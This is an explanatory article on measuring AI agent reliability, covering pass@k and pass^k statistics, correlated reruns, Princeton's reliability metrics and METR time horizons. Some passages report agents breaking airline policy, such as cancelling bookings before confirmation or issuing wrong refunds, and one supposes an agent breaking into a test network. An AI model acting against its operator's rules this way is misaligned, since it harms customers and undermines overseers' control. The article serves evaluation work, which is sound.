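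The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it in turn, AVERI with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks, and the institute with its own prompts. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but they used an old public model and public questions, so neither the model nor the questions needed protecting.

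The pilot is good evidence that the method works for a small model answering prompts. An agent would also need its tools and environment inside the enclave, including the booking database and the simulated customer, which the pilot didn't attempt. An enclave also can't help with tasks copied from public sources, since those may already be in the model's training data.

Secrecy also makes a faulty answer key harder to find. Cuadron and colleagues could correct τ-bench because anyone can read its tasks, and developers often notice a bad key when they study their agents' failures. In a double-blind test, the developer gets a score but can't see the runs behind it. The evaluator therefore needs independent reviewers who can confidentially read the tasks and regrade a sample of runs.

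## Why is occasional success weak evidence of reliability?

Suppose the grader never makes a mistake, and the airline's agent cancels the insured customer's ticket and arranges the right refund. That run proves the agent can handle such a request. But before letting the agent serve thousands of customers, the airline needs to know whether nearly all runs will end this well, and one success is weak evidence of that. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one run rules out only success rates below 5%.

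A single failure is stronger evidence about an agent's reliability than a single success. Suppose the agent's true success rate is either 99% or 60%. A success is 1.65 times as likely at 99% as at 60% (0.99/0.60), so it shifts the odds only a little, whereas a failure is 40 times as likely at 60% as at 99% (0.40/0.01). A recorded demonstration of one good run is therefore weak evidence of reliability, especially if someone picked it from several attempts.

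### Two agents with the same success rate

Evaluators who run each task several times can report two very different numbers. pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability $p$ and its runs are independent, then for that task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

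Both pass@k and pass^k equal the ordinary success rate when $k$ is 1. As $k$ grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. pass^k measures only one part of reliability, the consistency of outcomes, but a success rate alone does not show that part at all.

Two agents can each succeed in 60% of runs even if one is erratic, with a 60% chance of success on every task, and the other is predictable, always solving the same 60% of tasks and never the rest.

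| | Erratic agent | Predictable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 99.9% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 1.7% | 60% |

An airline could give the predictable agent the kinds of request it always handles correctly, if the airline can recognise them, and send the rest to staff. It couldn't safely leave any kind of request to the erratic agent. But someone who can check the results and discard the bad ones would much prefer the erratic agent, because eight attempts will almost always include a good one.

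A test that tries every task once can't distinguish these agents. A second try at each task shows the difference, because the erratic agent will succeed both times on about 36% of tasks and the predictable one on 60%. Yet Bjarnason and colleagues complain that many papers report only pass@1, often from a single run.

### Estimating both from the same runs

If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs at a task, the standard estimates are

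$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The pass@k estimate is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs, chosen from the $n$ runs, that contain at least one success. The pass^k estimate is the share that contain only successes.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) lists scores run by run. On a deduplication task, the old model GPT-4o succeeded in 4 of 10 runs. There are 120 ways to pick three of those runs. A developer could truthfully publish a pass@3 of 83%, because at least one run succeeds in 100 of those sets, or a pass^3 of 3%, because all three runs succeed in 4 of them.

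Cubing the observed 40% instead of counting gives 6.4%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain why in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. When the observed success rate is too high, cubing it raises the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it, so the errors don't cancel. If an agent's true success rate were 40% and an evaluator ran it ten times, the shortcut would give 9.3% on average, although the true pass^3 is 6.4%.

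Putting the benchmark's average success rate into the formula causes a different error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that pass^k is higher than the average success rate raised to the power $k$, unless every task has the same chance of success, in which case the two are equal. For the predictable agent, $0.6^8$ gives 1.7%, but the right answer is 60%. If we know only that an agent's average is 60%, we can therefore only place its pass^8 somewhere between 1.7% and 60%.

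### What a clean record proves

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* lists nine runs by Claude Fable 5 on the same deduplication task, all successful. The model's estimated success rate is therefore 100%, and the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, implying no uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu warn that a perfect record like this doesn't establish that the true probability of success is one.

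A better approach is to ask how unreliable the agent could be and still produce a clean record. If it fails with probability $q$, the chance of $n$ clean runs in a row is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record still allows at 95% confidence:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For nine clean runs, this is 28%. For 20 clean runs it is about 14%, so an agent with a perfect record over 20 runs might still fail one customer in seven. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean runs needed to support a claim:

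| Success rate to support | Independent clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If an agent fails once, it takes 473 runs instead of 299 to support a claim of 99% reliability. Many agent benchmarks, including τ-bench with its 165 original tasks, are too small to support that claim even if an agent gets every task right. This is one reason it is hard to estimate the length of tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time.

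These numbers hold only if the airline's future requests resemble the test and the runs are independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists several things repeated runs can share, such as a prompt template, the state of a cache or the difficulty of the task. If 299 runs all use a prompt that happens to suit the agent, they can all succeed, but the agent may do worse when someone edits the prompt.

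### Why reruns are not new tasks

Few evaluators have 299 different tasks, so it is natural to run a smaller set several times. The extra runs help less than their number suggests. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of an average success rate into two parts. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each,

$$\text{Var}(\bar{p}) = \frac{v}{M} + \frac{w}{MN}$$

Here $v$ measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task, and $w$ is the average variance due to luck within a task. Repeating the same tasks shrinks only the part due to luck. If the evaluator happened to choose easy tasks, running them again won't reveal that.

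The share $r = v/(v+w)$ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. With it, we can work out how many independent runs, each at a different task, would carry the same information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{MN}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks five times each, and the correlation between results on the same task is 0.6. The 250 runs provide as much information as $250/(1 + 4 \times 0.6) \approx 74$ independent runs. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, but treating all 250 runs as independent would give 2.5. Repeating the same 50 tasks indefinitely would raise the effective number of runs only to $50/0.6 \approx 83$, whereas running 250 different tasks once each would give 250.

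The two imaginary agents differ in this correlation. It is 0 for the erratic agent, so its 250 runs count as 250, and 1 for the predictable agent, whose reruns add nothing, so its 250 runs count as only 50.

Milletarì and Kundu use simulated data to show that treating repeated runs of the same task as independent can understate uncertainty. They drew success probabilities at random for 20 tasks and generated 100 runs of each. For the first 20 runs of each task, the standard error of the average success rate was 7.3 points, but calculating it as if all 400 runs were independent gave 2.5.

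The same problem affects *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that gives coding agents three attempts at each of 60 tasks. Its leaderboard publishes one pass rate per model and no results for individual tasks, so nobody can use it to calculate the correlation between attempts at the same task. The cautious solution is to count each model's 180 attempts as only 60 independent results. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 32.2%, a 20-point gap that is larger than the cautious margin of error of 17.3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 also leads GPT-6.1 Sol, by 46.1% to 33.9%. That 12.2-point gap is larger than the margin of about 10 points calculated by treating all attempts as independent, but smaller than the cautious margin.

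Reruns are still necessary for estimating pass^k, because an evaluator can't tell whether an agent is consistent without giving it the same task more than once. If the evaluator cares only about those 50 tasks, perhaps because they are the airline's most common requests, enough reruns can make the estimate as precise as needed. But reruns can't show how the agent would do on requests outside the test. An airline that ran the insured customer's cancellation 299 times without a failure would have good evidence of 99% reliability, but only on that request.

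### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tests whether models can repeatedly give correct answers to questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details, such as names or layout, but need the same reasoning. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

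The main score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which makes 16 correct answers out of 16. Kelly and colleagues estimate it by calculating pass^4 for each prompt from six answers, then multiplying the four results. One wrong answer out of a family's 24 lowers its score from 100% to 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the affected prompt avoid the wrong one.

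The top five models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single try. They got at least one of 16 answers right in every family, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 had to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% with all 16 required. Claude Fable 5.2, which was not among the top five, trailed it by 4 points on a single try (93.4%) and by 19 points with all 16 required (73.7%).

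Some of this drop is expected, because any imperfect model will eventually get a question wrong if the series is long enough. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 97.8% chance of getting each answer right, independent of the others, it would get 16 in a row only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a few families. That makes it more like the predictable agent than the erratic one, and users may be able to learn which questions to avoid. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, where more reasoning helped much less than it did on text.

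The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way. Four people answered the original question in each family, and 90.8% of their answers were right, even after Kelly and colleagues removed the families where two or more people failed, so on a single try the leading models seem to be at least as accurate as a typical person. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask the same people to answer 16 times, so we don't know whether people would do better on the strict score.

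Humanity's First Exam tests models' answers to single-turn prompts without tools, so it doesn't test agents. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that the results would reflect the model rather than its scaffold. An agent might do worse, because misreading a picture early in a run can cause errors in later steps, or better, because it can zoom in on the picture or check its count with a program.

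### Agents that have to succeed every time

When Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, they ran GPT-4o repeatedly on each of τ-bench's retail tasks. It succeeded in 61.2% of runs, but its pass^8, the estimated chance of succeeding in eight out of eight runs of the same task, was below 25%.

That result is a strong argument for testing agents more than once, but it is also somewhat reassuring. If GPT-4o had had a 61.2% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2%. It must have handled a fair number of tasks dependably.

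Current agents show the same mixture. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings, and gave each agent three attempts at each of three effort settings. *BizAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on long business tasks and passes a run only if the agent reaches the goal, follows the required process and violates none of the task's protections. The last column of the table shows what the result would be for an agent with the same chance of success on every task.

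| Agent | Success rate | All three runs succeed | If fully erratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (ShellBench) | 63.0% | 44.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (ShellBench) | 56.6% | 42.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (ShellBench) | 55.4% | 37.7% | 17.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol (BizAgentBench) | 61.3% | 40.0% | 23.0% |

On ShellBench, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 63.0% of attempts using the Claude Code scaffold. Of that, 44.7 percentage points came from tasks where all three attempts at the same effort setting succeeded. The other 18.3 points, or 29% of its successes, came from tasks that it also failed at least once at that setting. A user who judged the agent dependable at a task from one of those successes would have been wrong.

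Some of the failures in these figures are runs where the agent got the main thing right. On ShellBench's restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts across all agents chose the right place, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they didn't name the required source files. A language model graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and grading errors build up when every run has to pass. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of good runs at random, an agent that never makes a mistake will have a measured pass^8 of 66%.

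Comparing pass@k with pass^k can help explain why an agent fails. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of its tasks, which involve a series of analytical decisions. The model got every decision right in at least one attempt on 54% of the 48 tasks labelled "go", and in all three attempts on 31%. On the 18 tasks labelled "divert", no attempt got every decision right. More attempts could help the agent succeed on some of the "go" tasks, but the "divert" tasks probably need a better agent.

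Reporting only pass@k can also hide real progress. Milletarì and Kundu tested an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, on about 500 business tasks before and after further training. The training raised the success rate in all five of the benchmark's business areas, for instance from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support, but barely changed pass@20. It seems to have made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

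### When one success is enough

Repeated success matters less when someone can recognise a correct result, because they can run the agent many times and keep the result that works. Anthropic's agents failed several times at Fermat's Last Theorem before they succeeded, and those failures don't make the finished proof any less valid. An agent that finds a proof in 1% of its attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 299 attempts. This is the same calculation used to work out that the airline's agent needed 299 clean runs, with success and failure swapped.

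Yao and colleagues accept this point. They associate pass@k with tasks like programming, where software tests can check each attempt, and propose pass^k for work like customer service. But whether occasional success is enough depends more on how well attempts can be checked and how much harm a failure would do than on the type of work.

When an agent rarely succeeds, the checker must almost never pass a bad attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of attempts and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the failures. About half of the attempts that pass will be bad, because failures are 99 times as common as successes. If the checker wrongly passes 10% of failures, even an agent that never succeeds will have a measured pass@8 of 57%. Lean almost never passes a bad proof, provided someone has confirmed that the theorem it checks is the one they meant. Software tests are often much weaker, so a developer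 who keeps trying until the tests pass may end up with code that passes but is still wrong.

The checker also has to be available while the agent is working. A benchmark's hidden grader can pick the best of eight attempts, but a user has no such grader. On *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 54.6% and had a best-of-eight score of 68.3%. An agent that chooses by its own development scores keeps only about half of such a gain, which would put Claude at roughly 61%.

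For occasional success to be useful, failed attempts also have to be harmless and affordable. A mathematician can discard a bad proof, but an airline can't simply undo a mistaken cancellation after someone else has taken the seat. As Yao and colleagues note, a customer service agent has only one chance to serve the user. Even harmless failures add to the cost. At $2 per attempt and a 1% success rate, each success costs $200 on average.

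One success can also be enough to show that an agent has a dangerous ability. If an agent breaks into a well-defended test network once in 50 attempts, an attacker may be able to keep running it until it succeeds again. The success has to be genuine, so a break-in that relied on a password from a leaked answer file wouldn't count. The evaluator still needs many runs to estimate how often the attack would work, which matters if each failed attempt risks alerting the defenders.

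Showing that an agent can't do something takes much more evidence than showing that it can. Suppose an agent's attack works 3% of the time. An evaluator who tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries it 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one. To rule out a success rate of 3% or more with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 99 failed attempts in a row. Each attempt must also be long enough, because an agent that never succeeds within ten rounds of interaction with its environment may still succeed within a hundred. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore defines pass@k with a limit on the number of rounds.

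## What does reliability include besides a high success rate?

An airline could run its agent 299 times on the insured customer's cancellation without a failure and still not know how the agent would handle a booking system timeout or a customer who types in fragments. The airline also wouldn't know how much damage a failure would do, because the test produced none. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure these aspects of reliability separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

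Rabanser and colleagues looked at how fields such as aviation, nuclear power and carmaking judge a system's reliability, and found four concerns common to all of them. American aviation rules, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which limits the severity of failures as well as their number. The researchers turned the four concerns into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

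| Dimension | Question | What the metrics compare or score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Outcomes; mix of actions; order of actions; cost and time |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Tool faults; altered interfaces; reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it has probably failed? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
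| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Compliance; severity of harm |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. One was τ-bench's airline tasks, with 24 faulty tasks removed and 26 remaining. The other was GAIA, whose 165 questions require an assistant to browse the web, open files or run code to find a short answer. Under the paper's protocol, each agent attempts every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

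### The same request, five times

Outcome consistency measures how far repeated runs of a task agree. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of a task's runs that succeed, Rabanser and colleagues give the task a score of

$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

and average these scores over all the tasks. If the agent handles the insured customer's request correctly in all five runs, the task scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1.

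Rabanser and colleagues intended that last result because they wanted to separate reliability from ability. An agent that always fails at the same tasks is easier to plan around than an erratic one. But a broken set-up can also score well on the metric. In an earlier version of the GAIA scaffold, every task with an Excel file failed because a software component was missing, and five identical failures count as perfect consistency.

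Weak agents also get high consistency scores too easily. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an outcome consistency of 0.84 for the least accurate agent, Claude 3 Haiku, which answered 12.9% of questions correctly. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% correctly and scored 0.60. Much of this gap arises because the minimum possible score depends on the success rate. An agent with an average success rate of $\bar{p}$ can't score below $(2\bar{p}-1)^2$, which is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku and only 0.07 for GPT-5.5. If we rescale the scores so that each agent's minimum becomes 0 and the maximum stays at 1, they are 0.64 and 0.57. The rescaled score roughly estimates the correlation between runs of the same task, which the previous section used to count effective runs.

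The same arithmetic weakens the paper's finding that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. That may be true, but small models also fail more often, which raises their minimum consistency score.

A small number of runs inflates the metric further. If an agent succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $K$ independent runs, its expected score on that task is

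$$(2p-1)^2 + \frac{4p(1-p)}{K}$$

An agent that succeeds half the time at random should score 0 for consistency, but with five runs it averages 0.2. Rabanser and colleagues don't correct for this. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's online dashboard, explains that they want to describe the runs they observed, not estimate the results of further runs. The consistency scores in the early preprint are too low because their first formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results.

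The dashboard's airline scores also seem to come from three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (three for each of the 26 tasks), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five for each task) rounds to it. With three runs, the random agent would average 0.33, and GPT-5.5's outcome consistency of 0.829 would correspond to mixed results on 5 tasks, GPT-5.2's 0.795 to 6, and Claude 3 Haiku's 0.761 to 7. Differences of one or two tasks could easily be luck, so these scores can't show whether consistency has improved.

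### Different routes to the same refund

Two of the other consistency metrics compare the paths an agent takes. Suppose in one run the agent looks up the reservation, reads the notes, asks for confirmation and cancels. In a second run it reads the notes first, which is harmless. In a third it cancels before asking for confirmation, which breaks the airline's policy.

All three runs contain the same four actions, so they get a perfect score on the metric for the mix of actions. The metric for order counts the edits needed to turn one list of actions into another, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Each altered run is two edits from the original, so both score $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$, and neither metric distinguishes the harmless change from the violation.

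Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more consistent across runs in their mix of actions than in the order of those actions, which they take as a sign of unstable planning. Some of the gap is inevitable, since two runs with the same order must have the same mix, while runs with the same mix can differ in order. The researchers also accept that variation is sometimes useful. An agent that knows several routes may cope better when one is blocked, and a brainstorming tool should not always produce the same ideas. They therefore let users leave out these two metrics. At the chat desk, checking that confirmation always comes before cancellation would be more useful than a general preference for identical runs.

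### Timeouts and typos

The robustness metrics divide the success rate under altered conditions by the success rate under normal ones. For tool faults,

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

Rabanser and colleagues injected a fault into each tool call with probability 0.2. Most were timeouts, server errors, rate limits or lost connections, and a few were incomplete or garbled replies. An agent that succeeds on 80% of requests normally and 72% with faults scores 0.90 (72 divided by 80). In separate runs, the researchers changed the interface, for instance by renaming `reservation_id` to `reservationId` or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM. They also had GPT-4o write five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried typist. The insured customer might write "cant fly fri, dr says no, pls cancel".

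On GAIA, the 15 agents averaged 0.97 with tool faults, 0.98 with altered interfaces and 0.82 with reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle real technical failures well but do worse when instructions are reworded.

However, although the paper's code injected technical faults at a rate of 0.2, few of these faults reached the agents. The program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, and the retries succeed with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A fault therefore outlasts the retries and reaches the agent in only $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 2.1\%$ of calls. In a run with ten calls, the chance of meeting at least one such fault is about 19%, so an agent that gave up at the first one could still score about 0.81. The rewording, by contrast, affected every run. The results don't show that agents would cope well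 with a long outage in a booking system.

Some of the rewordings also changed the task. One of the paper's example questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one reworded version just asks about Paris, which is easier. Other rewordings may have lost details and made the question harder. GPT-4o was told to keep all the information, but the paper doesn't describe any check that it did.

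Rewording did less harm on the airline tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 there, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few tools, so a slight misreading often leads to the same calls, while on GAIA a slight misreading can start an entirely different web search.

### Asking the agent how sure it is

After each run, Rabanser and colleagues asked the agent to rate its confidence that it had succeeded, from 0 to 100. The Brier score compares these ratings with what happened:

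$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of ratings, $c_i$ is the confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that reports 90% confidence in the refund loses 0.01 if the refund was right and 0.81 if it was wrong.

Two further metrics show why a score is good or bad. Calibration measures how closely the agent's ratings match its actual success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds in about 80% of the runs it rates at 80%. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports 95% is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its ratings to find the 5% of runs that fail.

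Calibration improved clearly. On the airline tasks, it rose from 0.33 for Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to 0.89 for GPT-5.5 (April 2026). Discrimination also improved on the airline tasks, though from a low base, but did not improve noticeably on GAIA. The two measures don't always improve together. On GAIA, the confidence of the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash matched its overall success rate more closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro's did, but was a worse guide to which answers were right. Calibration rose from 0.71 to 0.79 while discrimination fell from 0.75 to 0.57, based on the GAIA results and the model names on Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google.

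The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use as the overall score for predictability, rises with accuracy even if an agent's confidence ratings contain no information about individual runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on the airline tasks, but an agent with the same success rate that reported 79.5% every time would score 0.837. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below the 0.761 it would have scored by always reporting its average success rate. An airline that wants to know whether the ratings are useful should look at discrimination, or compare the Brier score with this baseline.

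The ratings also come after the chat has ended, so staff could use them to choose which chats to review, but not to stop a wrong cancellation. In a real case that Rabanser and colleagues discuss, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. The researchers argue that calibration tests would have exposed the chatbot's misplaced confidence. This seems plausible, but they didn't test that chatbot, and a rating after the chat would have helped the customer only if someone had acted on it before he bought the ticket.

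### How bad the failures are

For safety, GPT-4o read the trajectories and looked for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. It also rated the severity of errors, which the metric converts to a weight of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of runs with no violation. $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average weight of the worst violation in each of the other runs. Together they give

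$$R_{\text{Saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 5 of 78 runs on the airline tasks, for a compliance of 0.936. Its harm score was 0.40, so its safety score was $1 - 0.064 \times 0.60 = 0.96$. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of 78 runs and scored 0.55. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent might behave well 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe in the other 1%, and a high consistency score shouldn't offset that. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement.

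But the safety score is itself an average. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 40 of 1,000 runs, such as skipping an identity check for the right customer. Another cancels a stranger's booking in 10 of 1,000 runs. Both score 0.99, since $40 \times 0.25 = 10 \times 1$. An airline would therefore also want the number of severe failures. It would need many more runs to rule out rare ones, as well as human checks of GPT-4o's verdicts, which Rabanser and colleagues leave for future work.

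### Did reliability improve?

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages give these results for the airline tasks:

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
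| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability, with moderate progress on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. This is partly because even weak agents get high reliability scores, which leaves little room for the scores to rise. Claude 3 Haiku fails four in five airline requests but still scores 0.70, because weak agents can be consistent and the robustness tests are mild. Across both benchmarks, the 15 agents' success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87. More than four fifths of the difference in reliability scores between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 comes from predictability, which rises automatically with accuracy.

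The separate metrics are better evidence that reliability doesn't simply follow from ability. Discrimination on GAIA didn't improve as much as accuracy, and an agent's consistency can vary with the kind of task. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on the airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA. However, each benchmark used only one scaffold, so the pattern might be different with another.

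These results also don't cover the strongest current models. On 25 November 2026, the dashboard still listed the same 15 agents, the newest being Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. It had no results for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Faulty grading can distort reliability metrics as well as success rates. Rabanser and colleagues compared results on all 50 airline tasks with results on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, predictability and safety were better for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate rose from 52.8% to 71.8% and its predictability from 0.56 to 0.78, while its robustness fell from 0.96 to 0.93. Predictability gains the most because an agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident when a wrong answer key marks it as failing. A wrong key doesn't necessarily lower consistency, because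 the agent can repeat the same good solution and be marked wrong every time.

### When someone has to step in

The four dimensions describe how an agent behaves up to and including its failures, but not what happens afterwards. If the agent cancels the wrong booking, the airline can probably restore the seat if someone notices within two minutes, but the seat may be gone by the time the passenger reaches the airport. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan and colleagues therefore add two dimensions for agents that act on the world or keep memories. Recoverability is whether people or software can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and how long this takes. Governability is whether people can audit and restrict the agent's decisions over time, including by deleting what it has stored.

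They also count a well-judged request for human help as a success. τ-bench's grader would fail an agent that handed the insured customer to staff without cancelling her ticket, because the database would be wrong. But if the agent had found contradictory notes about her insurance, the handover might have been the most reliable choice.

To limit the damage from bad decisions, Pan and colleagues recommend putting every action with outside effects through an independent check that the agent can't switch off. Depending on the risk, the check might log, pause or block the action, or ask a person to confirm it. An evaluator can then measure how many dangerous actions the check misses and how many harmless ones it stops. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 64 of 1,000 chats, and the check catches 90% of these but also stops 5% of the other chats. About 6 violations get through, and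 staff review about 104 chats, of which about 47 were fine. The airline has to decide whether the protection justifies the extra work.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant with such checks, but is unacceptable if it acts alone.

Pan and colleagues don't measure recovery or intervention in language-model agents. Their closest example is self-driving cars, whose makers had to report each time a car left autonomous mode during tests on California's roads. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo reported the most events, 224, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, compared with Zoox's 0.593. An airline that counted how often staff rescued its agent would likewise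 have to divide by the number of chats or tool calls. Even that rate would leave out failures nobody noticed, as the California figures omit dangerous moments when the car stayed in autonomous mode.

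## Do results carry over to longer tasks and real work?

An airline employee could cancel the insured customer's ticket in about five minutes. The airline might also want an agent to rewrite its booking software, which would take a programmer weeks. The agent's success rate on five-minute requests is poor evidence of whether it could do that. The best-known attempt to relate success to task length is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

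### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program grades each one. METR pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the task counts as $\sqrt{2 \times 8} = 4$ hours long. An agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

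$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length in human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the agent succeeds with any other probability $p$ is

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, the 80% horizon is 4 hours.

The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The human times come from people who are new to the project, whom METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares to a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code would be quicker, so an agent with a 16-hour horizon can't necessarily replace two days of that employee's work.

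### A constant chance of failure

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then halves with each additional stretch of length $T$, the 50% horizon:

$$p(t) = 0.5^{\,t/T}$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed on 71% of 8-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks. Its 99% horizon is $16 \times \ln 0.99 / \ln 0.5 = 0.23$ hours, or about 14 minutes. An airline that needed 99% reliability could give this agent only tasks of that length or shorter, even though it would complete half of all 16-hour tasks.

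The idea is plausible because a long task is a chain of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin it. But agents with the same 50% horizon can have very different 99% horizons, depending on the curve:

| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 16 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
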